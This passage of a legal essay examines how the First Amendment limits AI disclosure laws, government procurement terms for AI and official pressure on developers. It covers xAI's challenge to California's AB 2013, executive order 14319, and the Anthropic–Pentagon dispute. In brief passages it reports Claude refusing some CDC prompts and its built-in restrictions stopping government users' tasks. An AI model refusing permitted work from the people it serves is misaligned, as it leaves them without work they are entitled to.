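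Bernal then applied *Central Hudson* rather than the *Zauderer* test. He said he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but he noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the summaries. The vagueness claim did not persuade him either, since xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that the company had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals".

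Yet Bernal also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". To suspend a law before trial, a company has to show that it will probably succeed, and xAI had shown only that it might. Evidence could still show that the summaries do little for consumers or that California asked for more than it needed.

xAI has a reasonable complaint about this part of the ruling. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company argues that Bernal recognised that "consumer curiosity" can't justify a disclosure law and then speculated that California might someday prove something better. Under *Central Hudson* the state has to justify its rule, so a gap in the evidence ought to count against the state.

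California also faces a tradeoff, because accepting vaguer summaries reduces the risk to trade secrets but gives consumers less information. A patient would learn almost nothing useful from a heading such as "publicly available internet data", though publishing it would not harm xAI. The state would benefit from collecting examples of customers who chose or avoided a model because of a published summary.

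### The appeal

In July 2026 several groups filed briefs supporting California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that wrote on behalf of 28 other scholars and organisations, says the summary serves the same function as an ingredient label. It points out that xAI's own lawyer compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets. The group says that in a 2019 case about mobile phones, the Ninth Circuit extended the Zauderer test beyond misleading advertising. It also argues that a company's preference for silence matters little here, since no drug maker wants to list side effects.

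The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a second brief that also calls for a relaxed test. The institute exists to defend free speech, and its support for California suggests that people can favor both the First Amendment and this kind of regulation. In the institute's view, the public is less able to make decisions when companies control information about their own systems.

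The level of scrutiny the judges apply may matter more than who wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* notes that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for suing, and that their suits could hold up other laws. A lawyer for the nonprofit behind the first brief told Transformer he expected the judges to favour California.

The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyers where the state's power to demand information ends, the same question the Birkin bag problem raises. Popular AI reported that the court had not ruled by November 28. AB 2013 remains in force.

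One possible answer to Forrest is that businesses can be compelled to disclose only facts about what the customer gets. Training data would qualify because it affects what a model gets right and wrong, but a banker's working hours would not. This limit would protect most of AB 2013, but it fits poorly with the Oregon ruling that California relies on, because a drug maker's reasons for a price don't change how the pill works. California might still be safer relying on this narrower principle than on the one in its best precedent.

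The Supreme Court could change the rules first. On June 22 it asked for the federal government's opinion on the Oregon case, which it does in only about a dozen cases a term (Morgan, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, 2026). The drug manufacturers want the justices to decide whether a state can satisfy intermediate scrutiny just by aiming to correct "information asymmetries" about a product (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O’Day*, 2026). California has defended AB 2013 on much the same ground.

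### From facts to warnings

Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges follow an unstated rule of being warier when a law makes a company call its product harmful than when it makes the company explain how the product works. That gives a rough way to rank the duties that states have imposed or might impose on AI developers.

California requires companion chatbots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human to carry a notice that the user is talking to a machine. The notice is clearly factual and prevents a deception, so it should pass even the narrowest reading of the Zauderer test. However, it appears inside the conversation, and a law that required it after every message might fail for the same reason as the 13-language notice in *NIFLA*.

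Dataset summaries consist mostly of things a developer can count or look up. xAI has concentrated its attack on the two topics that ask about purposes, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that nobody argues about why developers clean data. That is true of removing duplicates. But a developer that stripped out racist forums or websites hostile to vaccines did so for reasons people argue about a great deal, and its explanation could start to resemble the reports in *X Corp.*

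California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to make safety disclosures that mix fact and judgement. Developers must report serious safety incidents to state officials, which involves stating what happened and judging whether it was serious enough to report. A requirement to report to officials may also be easier to defend than a requirement to make a public statement. xAI stresses this difference when it tries to distinguish the Oregon case from its own.

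Developers must also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and reduce the risks of their models. Publishing the procedures a company already follows is similar to publishing its terms of service. But an estimate of the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe is an opinion, and experts disagree about it.

The Ninth Circuit drew a similar line when it considered two California climate laws. It let the state require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked mandatory reports on indirect emissions and on the financial risks of climate change, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Bloomberg Law's *California Climate Reporting Rules Encounter Court Skepticism* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Nguyen had raised the concern at the January 2026 hearing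 that the risk reports sought controversial information. On that approach, a law requiring developers to report the tests they ran would be easier to defend than one requiring them to forecast the danger.

Unlike AB 2013, SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. This weakens any claim that the state is taking property, but it also lets a company leave out some of what the public would most like to know. In practice, xAI seems less opposed to safety frameworks than to data summaries, since it published its own framework in the same week that it sued over AB 2013.

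Warnings of harm are the hardest to defend. In the 2019 phone case, the Ninth Circuit let Berkeley require shops to tell customers that a phone carried in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. The judges said the requirement did not force shops to take sides in a heated political controversy. But later panels struck down cancer warnings where scientists disagreed about the risk.

A Colorado case shows a limit to courts' deference. A state law would have required social media platforms to tell users under 18 how social media affects their health and developing brains, with support from peer-reviewed articles or a collection of sources that the state maintained. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect, treating the subject as too disputed for the Zauderer test. A message telling teenagers how long they had been scrolling would have stated a fact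 about their use of the app, but this law would have made platforms warn their own customers of effects on the brain that the platforms dispute. A compulsory warning that chatbots damage young people's mental health would face the same objection.

### Can disclosure steer the answers?

Developers suspect that some disclosure laws are aimed at content. When xAI asked Bernal to suspend AB 2013, it cited legislative history suggesting that the law would help to "identify and mitigate biases", the National Law Review reported. xAI argued that California was trying to influence its models' opinions by targeting their training data. A developer that has to disclose which sources it left out might include them to avoid controversy, even if no official ordered it to.

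Bernal was not persuaded by xAI's argument. He reasoned that the language about bias that xAI quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute, and that nothing in AB 2013 lets the state censor a model because of its data. He acknowledged that some people might use the summaries to avoid models they think are politically slanted, but said customers are entitled to choose on that basis.

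He seems right about customers. The First Amendment doesn't protect a company from people who dislike its product once they know what is in it. Officials are more worrying because they can threaten a company as well as stop buying from it. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Signals Mixed Bag for Litigants in NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) describes how a judge answered this worry at the hearing in *X Corp.* A company can sue if officials pressure it informally, which lawyers call jawboning, and the judge did not think the fear of such pressure was a reason to strike down a statute.

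That remedy is limited because a phone call from an attorney general's office leaves little evidence, and a company that depends on the state's goodwill may give in without suing. Legislators can reduce the risk of such pressure by choosing questions that reveal less about officials' concerns. Developers can infer what officials are watching from a form with a box for "misinformation", but much less from a request for the ten largest sources of training data.

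### Sources instead of findings

Supporters of this view would reject the example statute because a finding about a drug's side effects is a fact about the drug rather than the assistant. The notice in *NIFLA* similarly described the state's services rather than the clinics' own. On some health questions, the finding would also be controversial.

People who hold this view would allow a law that made developers disclose which sources their assistants favour on health questions. A developer might have to reveal, for example, that its search tool ranks a national health agency first, or that it has given the model standing instructions to ignore certain websites. The developer knows these facts because it made the choices, and they would help a patient decide whether to trust the assistant. Under *X Corp.*, the law should require developers to disclose the policy but not their reasons for it.

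A duty to publish should cover only what the developer did. A model learns habits from billions of passages, and its developer often can't tell which of them shaped a particular answer, so a developer required to name the sources behind every answer would have to guess. Federal agencies can ask more of their own suppliers because the agencies are customers.

Under a disclosure law of this kind, a developer that distrusted medical journals could comply by stating publicly that its assistant gives them no special weight. It would not have to change anything else, so the law would not make the assistant show patients any peer-reviewed findings.

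## The view that government may set terms for the AI it uses

People who hold this view think a government, like any other customer, may decide what the AI it pays for says and does, and that a developer who dislikes the terms can turn down the sale. A health department that wants an assistant to quote peer-reviewed findings can buy one that does, which is simpler than passing a law. The department could copy the example statute's wording into a contract for its telephone helpline without violating anyone's rights. But this view doesn't support the statute itself, which would bind developers that have sold the state nothing.

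A government still has less freedom than a private customer. A bank may drop a supplier because it dislikes the owner's politics, but a public body usually may not. In 1996 the Supreme Court extended First Amendment protection to a Kansas rubbish collector who said county commissioners had ended his contract because he criticised them. It is hard to tell whether officials want a particular product or want to punish or control the company that makes it.

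### What public money can buy

Under the government speech doctrine, the government may take sides when it speaks for itself. It can campaign against smoking without paying for a campaign in favour, and it can hire a private agency to write the posters.

*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) applied similar reasoning to doctors. In 1988 the federal health department barred abortion counselling and referrals in the family planning projects it funded. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by five votes to four, because the government had merely chosen to fund one activity and not another. Clinics could still discuss abortion in a physically and financially separate programme. Chief Justice William Rehnquist added that no doctor had to express an opinion they did not hold, since they could say that the project did not cover abortion. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought the government was dictating what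 doctors told patients who trusted them. People may place similar trust in a public agency's AI assistant when they ask it for medical advice.

*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) limited the conditions that the government may attach to funding. Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, on condition that they did not spend it promoting prostitution and that they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The groups challenged only the required policy, and the Supreme Court struck it down by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the government may define what its money buys but may not use the money to control what the recipient says elsewhere. The required policy did control speech elsewhere, because a group that declared its opposition to prostitution in a federal programme could not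 then claim to be neutral in its other work. That made the requirement an unconstitutional condition, meaning a benefit offered on terms that make the recipient give up a constitutional right.

Roberts admitted that the line is not always clear. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought a government could reasonably choose partners who share its aims. But the distinction works fairly well for simple AI contracts. A tax agency can require its helpline assistant to explain the tax code without criticising it, but it can't require the developer to stop its public assistant from criticising the code or to announce the company's support for it.

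A drawback of this view is that the Free Speech Clause would probably not stop an agency from, for example, buying an assistant that praised the president to everyone who asked about their pension. Congress regularly forbids agencies to spend money on unauthorised publicity or propaganda, but this protects the public only if Congress keeps the ban and officials obey it.

However, some speech the government pays for is not its own. Congress once funded lawyers for poor clients on condition that the lawyers did not challenge welfare laws. The Supreme Court struck down the condition in *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001) because the lawyers spoke for their clients. If a state university bought an AI assistant to help students write essays, a student could similarly argue that the essays were not the state's message.

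### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Executive Order 14319, on July 23, 2025. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to the private market but should not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. It allows agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles.

- Truth-seeking: models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
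- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma. The White House budget office dropped the example when it restated the principles in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Naming one side's ideas as dogma would be a serious problem in a law that bound every developer, but it matters less in a purchasing rule because *Rust* lets the government prefer one message in what it funds.

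The memo, issued on December 11, 2025, applies the principles by requiring agencies to ask suppliers for at least four things: the model's acceptable use policy, a summary "card" describing matters such as its training and known risks, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more can ask about the standing instructions a model receives, what its filters block, how it scored in tests for bias, and whether the developer changed the model to satisfy a foreign government. Where practicable, agencies should not demand sensitive technical data such as a model's weights.

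Much of this resembles what California requires under AB 2013, but the supplier agrees to it by contract. A company that wants to keep its standing instructions secret can decline to sell to the government, whereas xAI can avoid AB 2013 only by leaving the California market.

Agencies had to put the principles into new contracts immediately and update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. Where practicable, they should also amend existing contracts before extending them. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

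The Department of Energy issued its version, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), on May 8, about two months after the deadline. Its standard clause requires suppliers to test for political bias, for example with pairs of matched prompts, and to fix at their own expense any systematic bias the government finds. Suppliers must recheck the system's compliance every year. If a supplier fails to fix a violation in time, the department may withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. The department has excluded the contracts under which outside organisations manage and operate its sites, because it has not yet worked out how to apply the policy to research.

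The department's clause is stricter than the memo in one respect. The memo apparently allows a developer to keep a political judgment in its model if users can readily see it. The clause prohibits the system from systematically favouring any ideology by default, even if the developer has disclosed the slant. A supplier could therefore fully disclose its choices and still lose payment. This is lawful enough as a customer's specification, but it gives the official who decides what counts as favouritism considerable power over the supplier.

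### A separate version for the government

The energy department's clause covers only systems "provided under this Contract". A supplier can therefore sell the department a neutral assistant while its public assistant expresses whatever views the developer prefers. This limit probably keeps the clause constitutional under *Alliance for Open Society*.

Separate versions are practical, at least for large developers. Anthropic has offered the defence department dedicated models called Claude Gov, which have fewer restrictions on use than its commercial models. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) because the agency was using an ordinary commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work.

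A supplier might not need to train a second model. Standing instructions can change an assistant's tone and tell it to present both sides of a political question. They are less reliable at removing habits learned in training, so if the government kept finding a slant in its tests, the developer might have to retrain the model. A small company that could afford only one model might then change it for everybody.

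The public would in that case get the government's preferred assistant without any law requiring it. A court would probably still see this as the company's own choice. The clinics in *Rust* had to pay for separate premises and staff if they wanted to keep discussing abortion, and the majority did not think the expense made the rule unconstitutional. The result would be different if an agency required the change to the public model by contract, or refused to buy from a company because of what its public assistant said about the president. That motive would be hard to prove, because agencies can usually find another reason to prefer a competitor.

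### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most serious dispute over a government's terms arose in national security, which M-26-04 does not cover. It was more about what the government could do with a model than about what the model said. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms always barred the defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the department nevertheless awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on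 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, the company argued that AI enables practices that existing law was not written to address. The department held that elected officials and their appointees decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto.

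Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei published his refusal on February 26, saying that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

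The penalties came the next day. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have barred an aircraft maker with a military contract from using Claude for payroll.

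A customer whose supplier rejects its terms can buy elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier. The order to contractors is much harder to defend as a customer's decision. It used the department's buying power to control private companies' dealings with each other, which had nothing to do with the military's own purchases.

### Two courts on the same refusal

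Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. One statute concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" who might manipulate the government's information technology.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. The department had written in a memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave the company a high security clearance. On March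 4, a day after Hegseth formalised the designation, a senior official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude to reflect its own moral views. Lin noted that the department tested each new model before deploying it, and that Anthropic could not access or change a model after that. She stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier. But in her view, the government exercised sovereign power when it banned the company from the whole government and cut it off from military contractors, so the more flexible test for disputes between the government and its contractors did not apply. She thought the government would lose under that test too.

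In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit panel reached the opposite result under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote on September 25 that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed.

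Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his opinion. He reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had kept buying from it. Even after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, the department kept negotiating and excluded the company only when the talks broke down. Katsas concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she found that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the free speech question.

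Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the department stopped wanting Claude because of the contract term. It explains less well why the department called the company a security risk instead of just ending the contract. Lin's evidence is more relevant to that question, especially the memo's complaints about the press. She was also reviewing broader measures, including the attempted boycott, which are much harder to justify by a disagreement about contract terms. Both judges accepted the central claim of the customer view, that the First Amendment does not require the government to keep buying from a company whose terms it rejects.

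*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, objects that the Washington ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk. That uncertainty could affect what companies say, because a developer that might be excluded for insisting on a restriction has a reason not to propose one, whether or not it intends to argue in public.

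On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If both existing rulings stand, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it cannot make those contractors give up Claude in their other business. The agencies that carried out Trump's ban also cannot enforce it.

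### Would forced retraining be compelled speech?

Neither court decided whether the department's demand would have compelled Anthropic to speak. Anthropic instead claimed that the government had retaliated against it for speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that even a principled refusal of a customer's terms is not itself speech, but that a company required to create bespoke expression could bring a claim like the web designer's in *303 Creative*. Such a claim would be stronger for a language model than for an animal trap, because a language model's makers build it partly out of text.

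The department's demand in February was more for permission than for new work. Anthropic's limits on military use were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing, so it could have complied by deleting two clauses. A compelled speech claim would be much more plausible if Claude still declined a task and the department ordered Anthropic to train it to obey.

To do that, the company's staff might have to write instructions and model answers endorsing conduct they think is wrong. They would be creating expression that the government specified, and the retrained model would then produce more of it. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when a court ordered it to help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone, saying that writing the necessary software would be compelled speech. The FBI found another way into the phone, so no appeals court decided the question.

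The government could answer that it wants a working tool, whatever the developer believes. Training a system to recognise a vehicle in drone footage involves some writing, but only incidentally, like the emails that law schools had to send on behalf of military recruiters. This answer seems persuasive for targeting and for much surveillance, where the output is a label or an alert. It would be much weaker if the department wanted Claude to write propaganda or argue that a war was just. Anthropic's objections don't fit this distinction neatly. Its doubts about the reliability of autonomous weapons were largely an engineering judgment, and a developer can object to building an unsafe machine without claiming that its output is speech.

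### What the Defense Production Act could reach

The view that government may set terms as a customer depends on the supplier being free to refuse. Hegseth's other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, would have removed that freedom. The act was passed in 1950, during the Korean War. As it stood in February 2026, it let the president require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other orders, with criminal penalties for wilful refusal. Trump used it in March 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators, although the company had already begun working on them with a medical manufacturer. In 2023 the Biden administration used the act's information-gathering powers to require developers of very powerful models to report on their safety tests.

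An order to deliver the existing Claude Gov ahead of other customers' orders would fall well within the act. An order for a Claude without restrictions is more doubtful. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could argue that its usage limits are regular terms of sale and that it has never supplied a model retrained to ignore them. The government could reply that the act also lets the president allocate services and facilities, and that a usage policy is not a term of sale under the rules. No court has settled whether the act covers such an order.

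Even if it did, the order would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, and the government could no longer argue that it was acting only as a customer. If a court treated the retraining as expressive, national security would surely count as a compelling interest. But the government would have trouble showing that it needed this particular company, since Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors without such concerns. Lin pointed to another contradiction, that by using the act the government would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before the department called it a threat.

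### Pressure without an order

Officials can also influence a developer without a contract or a statute. In his post announcing the ban, Trump warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not cooperate during the phase-out. Less explicit pressure is harder to judge, because officials may criticise companies and ask them to change.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) is the leading recent case. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with gun groups. The NRA alleged that, in a private meeting, she also offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped insuring such groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA had a plausible First Amendment claim. It said Vullo could forcefully condemn the NRA but could not use her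 regulatory power over the companies it relied on to punish its advocacy.

To decide whether an official has crossed the line from persuasion to coercion, courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences. No single factor is decisive. A senator who calls a chatbot's answer disgraceful is usually only persuading. If the official in charge of a developer's contract says the same thing and mentions that the contract is due for renewal, the developer will reasonably hear a threat.

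Lin cited *Vullo* to reject the government's claim that its dispute with Anthropic involved only business conduct. *Vullo* also resembles Hegseth's attempted boycott, since in both cases an official tried to put pressure on a target through companies that depended on the government.

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent formal demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots, asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism, put Trump last. Microsoft got a letter even though its assistant had reportedly declined to give a ranking. Bailey called such answers deceptive, cited the state's consumer protection law and asked for internal records on how the companies select or suppress information. He also suggested that the companies might lose a federal immunity that protects online services from some lawsuits.

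Bailey's defenders can argue that an investigation is not an order, and that a company may be deceiving customers if it advertises an objective assistant but secretly tilts its answers. That is a fair reason to examine the advertising. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and Bailey's investigation began with an opinion he disliked about a politician he supported. He also had the power to sue, made formal demands and named possible consequences, so most of the factors point to coercion. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order halting a Texas investigation of the watchdog Media Matters because the group had shown that the investigation was probably retaliation for its reporting.

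Missouri had itself complained of this kind of pressure as a lead plaintiff in a suit accusing the Biden administration of pushing social media platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown that they were entitled to sue. An AI company that received Bailey's letter would have a stronger case, since it could point to a demand addressed to itself. If the company instead quietly changed how its assistant talks about one president, users would probably never learn why the answers were different.

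## Whether a company has a moral claim to refuse to speak

When a developer quietly changes its assistant to please an attorney general, users lose answers they might have wanted. It is less clear that the official has wronged the company. Forcing a child to salute a flag obviously wrongs the child, but a company has no beliefs that it could be forced to act against. American courts often protect a company's right not to speak anyway, and the reasons courts and scholars give do not all apply to the same companies.

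Two imaginary developers illustrate the differences. One is a firm of six Catholic doctors who sell an assistant for Catholic families and advertise that it follows Church teaching. The other is a publicly traded company whose general-purpose assistant answers questions on every subject for hundreds of millions of people.

### The conscience of owners and staff

Lee (2020), in *The Conscience of Corporations and the Right Not to Speak*, calls it bizarre to attribute human characteristics to corporations. Lawyers usually avoid this by pointing to the people behind the company. When a Colorado bakery refused to design a cake for a same-sex wedding, its lawyers emphasised the beliefs of Jack Phillips, who owned it with his wife and designed most of its wedding cakes. At the Supreme Court hearing, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the seller was a corporation and asked who controlled its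 expression. The bakery's lawyer answered that in a small family company the shareholders decide. The Court ruled for the bakery in 2018 because state officials had shown hostility to Phillips's religion, so it did not settle who controls a corporation's expression.

The lawyer's answer works well for the six doctors, who own the firm, write its material and would themselves be the ones objecting. At the listed company, it is hard to say whose conscience counts. Many shareholders own their stakes through pension funds and don't know what the assistant says about abortion. Some engineers may want it to report the findings that management refuses to include, and a right of refusal would not protect their consciences. A large company controlled by one founder is between these two cases. In 2014 the Court excused three companies from providing contraceptives to employees because of their owners'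 religious beliefs, though it relied on a religious freedom statute rather than the First Amendment.

Critics object that owners are inconsistent when they accept protection from a corporation's debts because the law treats it as separate from them, but claim to be identical to it when they face regulation. The objection has some force, but it isn't decisive, because someone who accepts limited liability has made a bargain about money and has not agreed to give up religious objections to their own work.

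Courts can also protect a company without asking whether it has a conscience. Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the main opinion in Pacific Gas and Electric's case, drew on earlier decisions about compelled speech. According to Lee, the justices' private papers show that Powell had to handle those decisions carefully to keep references to conscience out of his opinion.

### Free speech as protection for thinkers

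*A Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* (Shiffrin, 2011) offers a more basic reason to doubt that compelled speech wrongs a company. Shiffrin argues that free speech mainly protects each person's interest in developing and using their mind freely. People cannot read one another's minds, so they need speech to be known by others and to test their beliefs, and they often need it to work out what they think. She notes that many prisoners in solitary confinement lose their grip on reality, and argues that severe limits on expression are a milder form of the same isolation.

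A corporation has no mind to isolate, and Shiffrin adds that competition and the need for profit make business speech less likely to be anyone's sincere opinion. She therefore thinks the law may protect it less than personal speech, and may base that protection on more practical reasons, such as its usefulness to listeners. She allows that some people in business sincerely believe what they say, which helps the doctors. She also excludes the press from the argument, and an AI developer would presumably claim to be more like a newspaper than a manufacturer. Blasi (2011), in *Seana Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Freedom of Speech*, thinks Shiffrin's theory supports the flag salute decision and wonders whether it casts doubt on *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling on corporate election spending.

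In the flag salute case, Shiffrin objects most to the state trying to change the pupil's mind by means that bypass reasoning. The pupil has to say and hear the words over and over, in a posture that suggests sincerity. She sees this as a problem even though the pupil can disown the pledge afterwards and reasonable observers will know that the school required it.

A government cannot do that to a company, but it could do something similar to the company's users. Suppose a law required an AI assistant to work an unlabeled official opinion into millions of friendly conversations. Shiffrin argues that even when a law regulates business speech, the government's reason for it must respect people's freedom to think for themselves. Her theory could therefore imply that this law is wrong even if it does not wrong the developer.

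### Freedom of association

A company is also a group of people working together, and Shiffrin values groups not only because they amplify opinions their members already hold, but also because people form ideas by arguing with one another. Free speech ought to protect a team's months of debate about how an assistant should discuss euthanasia. An order to add a paragraph to the assistant's answers would not stop that debate, though an order to let an official sit in on the team's meetings might.

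Courts have also considered how closely an organisation's views match its members'. Lee cites a case in which the Supreme Court let the NAACP, a civil rights group, assert its members' rights because it and they were "in every practical sense identical". In another, the Court held that admitting women would not interfere with the expressive association of Rotary clubs, which took no positions on public questions. The Catholic doctors are closer to the NAACP, while the listed company looks more like a Rotary club, especially if it trains its assistant to stay out of politics. A developer that tries hard to be neutral may therefore have a weaker claim to freedom of association than one with an agenda.

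### Property and freedom of contract

The listed company's simpler complaint is that it built the assistant, pays for the computers and should not have to run them for the state's benefit. European law recognises something like this as a separate right, the freedom to conduct a business. The claim is reasonable, but money can largely satisfy it. If the state paid a fair price for a paragraph under every answer, the company might have little left to complain about. The doctors would still object even if they were paid, as most people would object to taking a loyalty oath for money.

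Property rights also give a company no more reason to object to publishing required text than to installing required fire exits. American courts once took such economic objections seriously. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. The Court abandoned that approach during the New Deal and has since upheld most economic regulation.

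The legal scholar Schauer (2002) writes in *First Amendment Opportunism* that businesses then turned to free speech. He compares them to someone who has only a pipe wrench to drive a nail, which does the job badly and damages the wrench. His main business example is Virginia's ban on advertising drug prices, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1976. The state pharmacy board had sided with independent pharmacists who were worried about cheaper chains. If the board had fixed prices directly, the chains would have had almost no constitutional argument.

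Brown gives more recent examples of companies invoking free speech for purposes that have little to do with expression, such as selling prescription records or not displaying the full price of airline tickets. Shanor (2016) calls the First Amendment a "powerful deregulatory engine" and cites research by John Coates showing that businesses are increasingly displacing individuals as the amendment's beneficiaries.

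Schauer's pharmacy example suggests, as a rough test, that a company's speech objection is opportunistic if the company would object just as much to the same burden without any words involved. A developer that opposes publishing its data sources because competitors would copy them is trying to protect a trade secret, and would object even if the state seized a hard drive instead. But a developer that refuses to call a disputed treatment safe is objecting to what it would have to say.

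There are good replies to the charge of opportunism. A selfish motive doesn't make a claim false, and the plaintiffs in the Virginia case were consumers who wanted to know what their medicines cost. Zick, in *Restroom Use, Civil Rights, and Free Speech "Opportunism"*, is somewhat sceptical of the label and considers how it would apply to people who used free speech arguments to challenge laws restricting restrooms by gender. Schauer applies the label to defenders of nude dancing as well as to businesses. He also concedes that talk of misusing the First Amendment rests on the debatable assumption that it has a proper use. Lakier accepts that companies' victories limit how governments can regulate markets, but doubts that the Court has revived *Lochner* by protecting corporate speech too much.

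### What listeners gain from a company's speech

In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court moved away from basing a company's right to speak on its property rights. Two banks and three other companies, including Gillette, wanted to pay for publicity against a Massachusetts ballot proposal to allow a graduated income tax. State law made it a crime for a company to spend money on a ballot question that did not materially affect its business, and executives could be jailed for up to a year. The state's highest court upheld the law because it thought a company's right to speak came from its right to protect its property and business.

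The justices reversed that decision five to four. They thought the state court should have asked whether the law restricted speech the First Amendment protects, not what rights companies have. In the central passage, which the Federal Election Commission quotes in its account of the case, the majority wrote that the worth of speech in informing the public "does not depend on the identity of its source."

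*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) extended this approach to elections for office. The Court struck down a federal ban on independent spending by corporations to urge people to vote for or against a candidate. It also rejected the idea that media companies deserve more protection than other companies. This makes it harder to explain why a newspaper can refuse to print a candidate's reply but a software company cannot refuse something similar.

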